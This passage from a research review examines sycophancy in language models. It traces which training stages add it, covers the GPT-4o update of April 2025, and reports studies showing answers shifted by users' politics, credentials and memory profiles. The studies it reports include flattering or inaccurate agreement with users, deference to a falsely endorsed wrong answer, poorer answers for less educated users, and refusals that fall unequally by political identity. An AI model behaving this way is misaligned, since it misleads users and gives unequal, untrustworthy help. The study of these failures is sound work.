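These are counts, so they partly depend on how many questions each model answered correctly without the cue. Gupta and colleagues also report rates for OLMo-2 at each stage. The share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two stages. If this holds for other models, the main change comes from training them to imitate sample answers, before any training on people's preferences.

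Qwen2.5 is the exception, since its base version flipped more often than its released version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which might explain why the base version behaves like an assistant. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this, but Huang and Cai found that sycophancy rose in OLMo-3 when its developers added instruction-style data to pretraining, which makes the explanation more plausible. Base models are a less clean starting point for such comparisons than they were a few years ago.

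The figures for the other families are hard to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues, who tested four of the same five models. When a user's suggestion came before the question, their post-trained models flipped less often than the base versions because post-training had enlarged the models' margins. They explain the difference between the two papers by noting that flips and pushes measure different things, but the flip rates themselves moved in opposite directions. The mix of cues may partly explain this, since most of Gupta and colleagues' cues were not user suggestions. The chat format alone probably doesn't explain it, because Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without it and found that it neither created nor removed the behavior.

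Base models' internal activations contain some information about which prompts will flip the released versions. Gupta and colleagues recorded which prompts had flipped each released model, gave the same prompts to its base version, and tried to identify the ones that had flipped from the base version's activations. As a control, they repeated this with the cue removed, in case the questions that flipped were just harder. They scored the separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four families other than Qwen, a suggestion by the user raised the score by 0.17 over the control. Five other kinds of cue raised it by an average of 0.03.

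Base models therefore seem to register a user's suggestion even where they don't follow it, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already move toward an endorsed answer. Post-training could then strengthen the connection between registering a suggestion and following it. If so, whether post-training "adds" or "amplifies" tailoring would depend partly on whether one measures what the model registers or how it answers. The evidence comes from single-letter answers, and Gupta and colleagues say a pilot with written reasoning found a much weaker and largely unrelated signal.

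### Sycophancy from data without sycophancy

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, place the main increase later, at preference training. They tested versions of OLMo-3-7B on 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to claims that research proves it wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO). A final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the rate about the same.

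DPO trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start of this stage. OLMo 3's developers built 125,000 of their pairs, nearly half the total, without comparing the two responses in each pair. They assumed that a large model writes better than a tiny one, so they used Qwen3-32B's response as the preferred one and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected one. In Blank and colleagues' test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one.

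To find out whether this difference mattered, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new models on responses from different pairs of teachers. How often the trained model gave way depended closely on this quantity:

ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

This measure is 0 when the teachers are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for the original pair, and it accounted for 76% of the variation among the trained models. Swapping which teacher was preferred showed the effect most clearly. With Qwen3-32B as the preferred teacher, the trained model gave way 35% of the time. With the same responses but the labels reversed, it gave way 0.6% of the time, down from 12% before training.

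The training data contained almost no sycophancy to copy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 examples that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't fall.

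They explain the transfer by what DPO implicitly rewards. If one teacher writes every preferred response and the other writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is how much more likely the first teacher is than the second to write a given answer. Training then pulls the model toward the first teacher's general habits, including its habit of giving way to the user, even though no training example shows it. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did, so the contrast between the teachers matters. Six related methods that also use contrasts raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

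This complicates the account in which raters' bias passes into the reward. Shapira and colleagues' theorem could still describe the final step, since DPO's implicit reward may favor giving way in an argument even if it doesn't favor agreement in the training examples. But that reward came from the choice of teachers and didn't require raters who like agreement, so a rise in sycophancy after preference training isn't by itself evidence that a model learned to seek approval.

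DPO does not always have this effect either. The developers of Tülu 3 collected responses from many models and had a GPT model judge them. In the official versions, sycophancy fell slightly from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, in line with what Yao and colleagues found. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with the two Qwen teachers, sycophancy more than doubled.

Gupta et al. and Blank et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gupta et al. found the big change in OLMo-2 between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. Blank et al. tested no base models and studied OLMo-3 from supervised fine-tuning onward. Gupta et al. also left out the "Are you sure?" test, while Blank et al. used only objections of that type. Supervised fine-tuning and the training after it can both add sycophancy, and how much each adds depends on how the developer trains the model. As with the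 other open-model studies, the evidence comes mostly from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

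OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). On this account, one part of the reward restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it, so feedback training could have reduced or increased it depending on the balance. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

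OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it. The users' approval is weak reassurance, since a model trained partly on users' ratings should do well in a trial that measures whether users like it.

Whether the update made the model tailor its answers is a separate question. lennxa's blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reproduces OpenAI's description of the behavior, which included flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Flattering everyone is indiscriminate. Validating doubts and fueling anger depend on what the user has said, but a model can do both by repeating the feeling in the message, which is closer to echoing. If Anna and Ben had each written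 that they were furious with their landlord, a model that behaved this way would have fueled the anger of both.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes sycophancy as a problem with ChatGPT's default personality. It notes that 500 million people use the product each week and that one default can't suit them all. This wording suggests a change that affected everyone. None of these accounts compares the answers different kinds of users got to the same question.

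Any tailoring could have come from user memory. In the passages Willison quotes, OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The incident is therefore best read as indiscriminate agreement and echoing, though some tailoring is possible but not demonstrated. It supports the claim that user ratings can push a deployed model toward sycophancy, but less firmly than an experiment would, because OpenAI changed several things at once and diagnosed the cause itself.

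### Which behavior training adds

The studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from, partly because they measured different behaviors. The table groups their results by what the user or another source told the model.

| What the model was given | Effect of training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in the prompt | Base models already respond, and post-training widens the differences between speakers in three families | Yao and colleagues |
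| A suggestion or other misleading cue | Following it becomes far more common with post-training, except in Qwen2.5 | Gupta and colleagues |
| An objection to an answer already given | Giving way appears mainly with post-training, and preference training can raise or lower it | Yao and colleagues; Blank and colleagues |
| A false belief or invalid claim | Optimization raises or lowers agreement, depending on the reward | Shapira and colleagues; Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
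| Work that the user likes or dislikes | Reinforcement learning made comments follow the user's preference more closely | Sharma and colleagues |
| Ordinary conversations with the public | User ratings probably contributed to general flattery and validation | OpenAI |

In every row but the last, the model had an explicit claim, cue, objection or preference to respond to, so the well-supported effects of training concern echoing, giving way and indiscriminate agreement. Williams and colleagues showed that feedback can create tailoring, but their users were simulated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile raises inappropriate agreement, but they tested fully trained assistants, so we can't tell which stage of training was responsible.

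Base models give more weight to what a professor says than to what an unreliable stranger says, so they use information about a speaker before any feedback training. They could plausibly also answer Anna and Ben differently, as the text-prediction view implies. But a model could weigh a speaker's credibility without guessing what a listener wants to hear.

Blank and colleagues' result suggests another way a model could learn tailoring. If a model can learn to give way from examples that never show that behavior, it might learn to tailor in the same way, from a teacher that tailors more than the model it is paired with. None of the examples would need to mention politics, and the problem would not show up in an audit of raters' preferences. Researchers could check this by choosing teachers with different identity effects and running the four-condition test on the model before and after DPO.

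## How politics, group identity and expertise change answers

A user's political ideology changes answers to political questions more reliably than any other fact the user can disclose. Race, gender, age and education make little difference when the user also names an ideology. Claiming expertise seems to have little additional effect when the user has already given an opinion, although models often defer to a third party with an impressive title. Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished assistants, so it shows more about which facts matter than about why they do.

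### Political identity and stated opinion

The four-condition experiment by Fu and colleagues examines political identity in the most detail. Its nine user types range from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives and include a centrist group called Stressed Sideliners. The dilemmas cover the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas and the news passages, and each passage had to contain evidence for both sides. In one passage, after a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses report moving to cheaper areas nearby.

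When the prompt added only the user's identity, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shifted the most. Their comments moved up to 9 points to the right for conservative users and up to 7 points to the left for progressive ones. GLM-4.7's identity effect was 14.4, close to Kimi-K2.5's, and it was among the models least affected by a stated opinion. Like Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B showed the opposite pattern, with an identity effect of 4.0 and an opinion effect of 8.3.

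Fu and colleagues don't explain why models that respond strongly to one signal tend to respond weakly to the other. One possibility is that a model trained to be balanced responds to the opinion, a first-person argument for one side, by supplying the other side. That could explain why Kimi-K2.5 moved against stated opinions. The identity paragraph makes no argument, so the model would have nothing to counter. If this is right, training for balance could make a model look resistant on ordinary sycophancy tests without reducing how much it tailors answers to the user's identity.

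Fu and colleagues point out that when a model infers a person's stance from a group label, the stereotype it relies on can be accurate about the group and still fail to account for individual differences. In their description of Faith and Flag Conservatives, 75% strongly favor military strength over diplomacy, so a model that assumed this of every member would be wrong about one in four.

The model didn't always have to guess the user's view, because the same description mentions military spending and the use of force, which are among the experiment's topics. On those questions, the description nearly states the user's view, so a model that follows it is closer to echoing. On the minimum wage, the model has to infer the user's view, knowing only that the group is economically conservative. Comparing the identity effect between topics the descriptions mention and topics they don't would help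 separate echoing from inference.

More conservative users didn't always get more conservative answers. Six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the type furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash moved only about 1 point for the Faith and Flag group. Fu and colleagues read the responses and found that the affected models had become more detached. Instead of adopting the group's outlook, these models observed that the text targeted the group. A strong label can therefore lead a model to write about a group instead of writing for one of its members.

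### When a user's opinion doesn't fit the label

People often hold opinions that are unusual for their group. If Ben, the conservative club chairman, argues for a higher minimum wage, a model responding to him should give more weight to his argument than to his club membership.

Some models seem to do the reverse. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right of its baseline and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved 6.8. Fu and colleagues present these as cases where identity outweighed opinion in some models, not as a general rule. They advise caution about the exact sizes because their three judges agreed least in this condition, with rank correlations between pairs as low as 0.38.

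The opinions themselves are another reason for caution. In the opinion-only condition, GPT-4.1 wrote narratives with no trace of the speaker's identity. In the combined condition, it wrote them in the voice of each user type, which may have weakened the opinions that didn't fit that type. One published example is supposed to be a right-leaning argument about family leave from a member of the Outsider Left, a progressive user type. The speaker mentions a cousin who negotiated extra time off, but complains that she had to beg for it and ends by calling for paid leave to become a right, which is a left-leaning argument. If the left-leaning narratives written for conservatives had the same fault, the models that moved right may have been following what the user wrote.

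Human annotators identified the intended direction of all ten neutral narratives they checked. For the 30 narratives written in a persona's voice, the reported checks were for invented facts and consistency with the persona, not for direction. This makes the conflict results the weakest part of the study. The results for identity alone don't depend on these narratives.

When a user disclosed both identity and opinion, the combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the two separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger separate shift, even when identity and opinion pointed the same way. Part of the reason may be that a stated opinion makes it unnecessary to guess the user's view, and part may be that a comment already well to one side of a bounded scale has less room to move.

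Answers tailored to identity were also harder to recognize as biased. The judges marked whether each comment treated one position as the only defensible one and whether it left out one side's facts.

| What the prompt added | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Omits one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

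Identity raised both rates, but less than opinion did. A user who reveals their identity but gives no opinion therefore gets a slanted answer that looks fairly balanced, and has no stated view to compare it with. These rates are averages over all 13 models, so they don't compare identity and opinion shifts of equal size.

Giving the assistant its own political persona didn't stop it from tailoring its comments to the user. In a further test, Fu and colleagues told five models to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The assigned character accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variation in where the comments fell on the political scale, but for no more than 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's information moved them. Instructing an assistant to be a centrist would probably change its starting point but leave most of the tailoring in place.

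This test also weakens the case for dividing models into those that follow identity and those that follow opinion. For Mistral-Small, one of the role-playing models, identity explained 12.3% of the variation in stance and opinion explained 6.6%, although the model had seemed more responsive to opinion in the main experiment. The test used only three user types and a different statistic. The finding that the two effects can differ is safer to rely on than the ranking of any particular model.

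### What a short biography changes

The identity paragraphs in that experiment were long and full of political detail, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a much smaller cue. Their simulated user gives a two-sentence introduction, for example as a liberal Black man in his forties with a secondary education, and then asks a question from a national election survey. They combined three ideologies, ten racial or ethnic groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education into 2,700 profiles. With 116 usable questions, a model that always answered gave about 313,000 answers.

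The table shows how far each model's answer moved on the five-point scale compared with its answer to an ideologically neutral user, after controlling for the other characteristics, the topic and the country. Positive numbers mean the answer moved in the liberal direction.

| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.46 | −0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.51 | −0.17 |
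| Command A | +0.59 | −0.24 |
| Mistral Large | +0.71 | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.51 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.52 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.90 | −0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.87 | −0.60 |

All eight models moved toward the user, and six moved further for liberals than for conservatives. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the liberal shift was about three times as large, and a test with only conservative users would have made them look almost unaffected by the user's politics. The larger liberal shift is surprising if models lean left, since they should have more room to move right. Perhaps a model's answers stay near the middle for a neutral user and show its own leaning more when the user seems to share it.

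One word was enough to produce these shifts, and the biography contained no policy views. The study is therefore better evidence than the experiment with the nine voter types that models infer users' views, although a position on climate spending is easy to infer from "liberal". Because the questions were multiple choice, the results can show that a model picked "somewhat favor" for one user and "neither" for another, but not whether it would have given them different facts in a written answer.

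Users' other characteristics mattered much less than ideology. Ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers that the other factors left unexplained, while no other characteristic accounted for more than 2%. The largest gender difference was 0.28 points, between non-binary users and men in Command A. A postgraduate degree moved answers by at most 0.14 points compared with secondary education, and age moved them by at most 0.07 points compared with a user of 40. Compared with answers to white users, answers to other racial and ethnic groups ranged from 0.17 points more conservative to 0.22 points more liberal.

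Many of the smallest effects may be noise. Each profile and each question appears many times in the data, so the answers aren't independent. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues corrected for this, every ideology and gender effect remained statistically significant, but 18 race effects, six age effects and four education effects did not.

These results leave open whether models often infer a user's politics from race or gender, because every biography also described the user's ideology, even if only as neutral. When a biography says the user is conservative, the user's race adds little information about their politics. The analysis also estimated one average effect for each characteristic across all users, which could hide a large effect among those described as ideologically neutral. Profiles that leave ideology out would be a better test of stereotyping by group.

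Politics also affected whether users got an answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the biography prompts, even after repeated attempts. It failed for 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones, usually because it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing an option. The team left the model out of the main biography results because it gave so few usable ratings. Offering overviews more often to conservatives is a difference in treatment, even though an overview may be a better reply to a contested question than a rating.

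Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same policy questions with terms that opposing sides prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In the multiple-choice format, the choice of terms shifted answers by 0.16 to 1.55 points, with the largest change in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Unlike a biography, a loaded term also changes the question, so a model may respond to what "illegal" implies about the migrants without inferring anything about the user.

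Both studies rely on English prompts and English-speaking countries. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study cited by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, found that many models also moved toward a user's declared left-wing or right-wing ideology. American party labels alone are therefore less likely to be responsible.

### A user's credentials and other people's authority

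When a user says "I'm a doctor, and I think the answer is B," deferring to her could be a way to please her. If she says "my doctor thinks the answer is B" instead, deferring is more likely to be a judgment about evidence, because the credential belongs to someone outside the conversation. Experiments on expertise often test only one of these cases.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Adding a claim about the user's level of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4% within any one model. Kumar and Chopra (2026), summarizing the same work in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, report that stating the belief in the first person also had more effect than stating it in the third person. The models were mainly echoing the user's belief, and her qualifications made little difference.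 This suggests that the mathematics professor who endorsed false sums in Wei and colleagues' test would have swayed models nearly as much without the title.

The pattern is different when the title belongs to someone else. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. In one line after each question, they told the model that a person with a given title thought the answer was X. They gave no reasons and changed only the title. In medicine, the person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when the person endorsed a wrong answer.

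| Model | No endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54% | 52% | 51% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 65% | 62% | 59% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 36% | 35% | 34% | 27% |

Accuracy fell in all four models as the title became more impressive, and it fell most steeply at the highest title. A chief resident lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 9 points from its baseline, and a physician lowered it by 36. Mammen and colleagues also found that the model became more confident when a physician misled it.

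Comparisons with the baseline are less reliable than the ranking of titles. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose 18 points when a student endorsed a wrong answer, which can't be deference. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting the models write answers, so the endorsement may have just prompted the model to choose a letter. Comparing one title with another avoids this problem because the prompts are otherwise identical. The ranking wasn't universal, though. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more accurate with a wrong endorsement than without one, whoever gave it.

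Reading the letters directly also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Mammen and colleagues report that models trained for reasoning were about as susceptible as the others, but the test gave those models no chance to reason before answering. They might have caught the physician's mistake if they had worked through the problem first.

A second study by some of the same researchers had a similar result. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that accuracy on medical questions fell more when the misleading professional had more authority. According to Kumar and Chopra, the team could reproduce many of the wrong answers by copying the internal change that an endorsement caused on the same question. A single change averaged over all questions had little effect. Deference to authority may therefore depend more on the question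 than it would if the model simply used one internal signal for status.

### Comparing an expert user with a verified source

Kumar and Chopra compared the two cases directly. One prompt attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source", while in the other the user claimed to be a domain expert and said they were pretty sure of the same answer. They tested five open models along with GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

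In seven of the eight models, the verified source changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it to wrong ones. Neither the source nor the user made the eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answer wrongly more often. In most of the other models, the source had more influence than the user. The figures below come from a test on 512 questions and show how often each model assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one.

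| Model | Verified source endorses the wrong answer | Expert user endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 25% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 69% | 35% |

The models also seem to process the two cues somewhat differently. For each cue, Kumar and Chopra calculated the average change it caused in a model's internal activations, then removed that component while the model answered. Removing the source component reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points in these three models. Removing the user component reduced agreement with the user by 16 to 42 points, but reduced agreement with the wrong source by at most 11.

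The user and source components are only partly separate, however. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source component reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user component did. Kumar and Chopra's interpretation is that both cues share a large component that registers an endorsement and differ in a small part that depends on who is speaking. Whether or not they are right, training a model not to defer to users won't necessarily stop it from deferring to a misleading document.

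The experiment doesn't show that models always give a third party's word more weight than a user's. The source was "verified" and the user was only "pretty sure", so the prompts differed in the strength of the claim as well as in who made it. A follow-up matched the wording more closely, but it compared a "verified expert source" with "the user", so the source still had a credential that the user lacked. The experiment also had no user without expertise, so it can't show whether claiming to be an expert had any effect. Wang and colleagues' finding suggests that it had little, though they tested an earlier set of models.

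Deferring to authority can also be correct. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to its answer to a two-option question, and a physician who is right 90% of the time endorses the other option. Combining the model's odds of 4 to 1 for its answer with the physician's odds of 9 to 1 against it gives a probability of 9/13, or 69%, that the physician is right. If the model had started at 98%, it should have kept its answer with 84% confidence. A student who is right 60% of the time shouldn't change the model's answer in either case. A sensible model would therefore also rank speakers by expertise, as base models already do to some extent.

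Giving a credential more weight because it belongs to the user would count as sycophancy. An experiment could test for this by independently varying whether the speaker is the user or someone else and whether the speaker is a physician or a student. If being a physician makes the model more likely to accept a wrong answer by the same amount for the user and a third party, the model is weighing testimony, but if the effect is larger for the user, the model is favoring the user. Existing studies cover parts of this design, but they use different models and wording, so their results can't simply be combined.

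Models' responses to students' endorsements are some evidence that they don't just weigh testimony. On MedQA, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 13 points when a first-year medical student endorsed the correct answer, but only by 2 when the student endorsed a wrong one. (Mammen and colleagues describe the first effect as near zero in their discussion, but their table shows the 13-point drop.) Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B were also less accurate when the student was right than when the student was wrong. These models were moving away from whatever the student chose, which would make sense only if first-year medical students did worse than random guessing.

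### Worse answers for less educated users

Agreement isn't the only thing that can vary with a user's standing. One example is the sandbagging that Perez and colleagues reported in 2022, in which models endorsed more common misconceptions for users who seemed less educated. (Researchers now use the word mostly for deliberate underperformance on a test.)

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) extended the question to English proficiency and country of origin. It tested three leading models of the time and found that problems with accuracy, truthfulness and refusals were more common for users who had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. If that were still true, models would be giving the most wrong answers to the people least able to spot them.

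Both results come from models that developers have since replaced several times. The newer experiments test the question only indirectly. In the study of 56 open models, describing the user almost never reversed a correct answer, but the study would not have detected refusals, vague explanations or omitted warnings. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the user's education in tests of recent models, but they measured political stance, which has no correct answer.

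A model might give less accurate answers to less educated users for several reasons. For example, it might tell a professor that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but tell a user who left school at fifteen that it does. The second answer may be sycophantic, matching a myth the model infers he believes. The model may instead predict that he would understand little, and give him a careless or oversimplified answer. Or it may be imitating a register from its training text, where questions from people with little schooling tend to appear alongside less accurate replies. The first two explanations both involve a stereotype, about what the user believes in the first case and what he can understand in the second.

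These explanations make different predictions. If the model is trying to please, the gap should appear mainly on questions with a popular wrong answer and disappear when the user says they doubt that answer. If the model expects little of the user, the gap should extend to questions without a popular wrong answer, and asking for a full technical explanation might reduce it. If the model is imitating a register, the way the question is written should matter more than the user's biography, so a polished question from someone who left school early would get a better answer than a misspelled one from a professor. Base models should show this effect too, since it requires no feedback training.

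The errors in the 2022 result were common misconceptions, so they could reflect an attempt to please users, but imitation of ordinary text would explain them equally well. The refusals in the 2024 study are harder to explain as an attempt to please, because few people enjoy being refused. Low expectations or excessive caution toward people who seem vulnerable would explain them better.

Evidence also suggests that models link the way people write with the titles they hold. Mammen and colleagues compared correct answers to questions written in an expert's style and in a novice's style, without titles, and calculated the average difference in the model's activations. Subtracting this difference made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. A user's style and a stated credential may therefore affect a model through some of the same internal features. If so, probing those features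 wouldn't show whether the style or the credential caused a bad answer, and researchers would need to vary the two separately.

The results for medical students could be followed up with a test in which a user who describes himself as a beginner proposes the correct answer. A sycophantic model should agree with him, but a model that expects beginners to be wrong, and responds to him as those four models did to the first-year student, would become less likely to give the right answer because he had suggested it.

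## Whether models infer who the user is and act on it

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the user's identity into the prompt, but ordinary users rarely introduce themselves that way. If Ben has spent two weeks asking an assistant about tax forms and a speech for his club, the assistant must infer his politics from those requests before it can tailor an answer to his views. Stored information about a user often changes a model's answers, sometimes by a lot, but it's less clear how often the model is responding to that particular person.

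### Two weeks of real conversation

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask an assistant. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and checked how the models' answers to new questions changed.

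One test measured agreement in personal advice. Its ten scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten, the forum's members had decided that the poster did. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile extracted from that conversation. The last two columns of the table show the change in percentage points.

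| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the whole conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Memory profiles had a very large effect on Gemini and Claude, but probably not because of what they revealed about the students. Each profile summarized a conversation, yet the whole conversation, which held at least as much information, raised Claude's rate by only 2 points. Unlike the conversation, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information.

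Other results also look more like indiscriminate agreement than tailoring. Unrelated synthetic conversations with no details about any user raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The students rated two models' guesses about personality, and more accurate guesses didn't go with more agreement. The study never gave a model another student's profile, which would have been the most direct check.

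The sample is also smaller than it looks. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so Gemini's 45-point increase is strictly the estimate for the eight students who were neither. The other groups didn't differ significantly, but with groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference. Llama's 25-point increase excludes the 38% of conversations that made the model produce gibberish.

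### When the model guesses a user's politics

The second test is closer to a test of tailoring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and healthcare, with and without the student's conversation as context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately each model had guessed their politics from the conversation.

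Access to the conversation did not significantly change how closely explanations matched students' views on average. But when the models had access, the match was closer for students whose politics they had guessed more accurately. Each step up the accuracy scale was associated with a match 0.20 points closer for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini. Explanations were therefore about 0.4 points (Claude) or 0.24 points (GPT 4.1 Mini) closer to a student's views when the model described their politics very accurately than when it made no guess.

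This is what we would expect to see if the model tailored its answers, and the users were real people who hadn't written a biography for the experiment. However, the researchers couldn't assign accurate guesses to some students and inaccurate ones to others. A student whose politics were easy to guess may have stated opinions during the two weeks, in which case the model could have been echoing them.

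The students' rating habits could also explain some of the association. Some people give high marks to everything, so they would rate both the model's guess about them and its explanation of tax policy highly even if the model had tailored nothing. The regression has no separate term for how students who rated the guess highly rated the explanations written without their conversation. A stronger test would also show each student an explanation based on someone else's conversation, without telling them which was which.

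Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but the conversation may not have caused all of these differences. The prompt asked for any one policy, and the models' wording is partly random, so two explanations written without any conversation could also have differed.

### What a matching profile tells a model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the comparison that the student experiment lacked. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic people and gave each message to 14 models alone, after a one-paragraph profile of the person it was written for, or after a profile of someone else. The matching profile produced the rise of about 7 percentage points mentioned earlier, while the wrong profile produced a rise of 0.35 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

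The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when a profile was added, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The size of the increase partly reflects how close each model already was to agreeing. Opus agreed inappropriately with about 6 of the 3,298 messages without a profile and about 16 with one, so its 0.3-point increase more than doubled its rate. As with flip rates, a model can also move toward the user without being counted as agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models with low rates often shifted from a soft challenge to a neutral answer, a change that shows up on their seven-step scale but not in the yes-or-no measure.

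The study also gives some indirect evidence about the effect of model size, because it includes four pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same developer and generation. The table averages the published increases for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims.

| Pair | Increase in the smaller-tier model | Increase in the larger-tier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o | 21.4 | 17.6 |
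| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Sonnet | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The profile affected the smaller-tier model more in every pair, contrary to the prediction that more capable models tailor their answers more. The Claude differences are too small to be strong evidence, and the models in a pair may differ in training as well as size. The profile raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate by about 9 points, compared with 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models were not always less affected.

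### Pleasing the user or believing the claim

The matching profile may raise agreement partly by making the user's claim more believable, and not only by showing the model whom to please. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write every message around a feature of the person that would make disagreement awkward, such as a credential stretched to cover an unrelated field, a political identity that would make a correction feel partisan, or the person's pride in being logical.

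The results for different kinds of claim help to separate the two explanations.

| Kind of claim | Inappropriate agreement without a profile | Increase with the matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| About the nature of the AI | 18.9% | +11.6 |
| About the user's own qualities | 29.8% | +6.0 |
| Factual | 16.6% | +5.2 |

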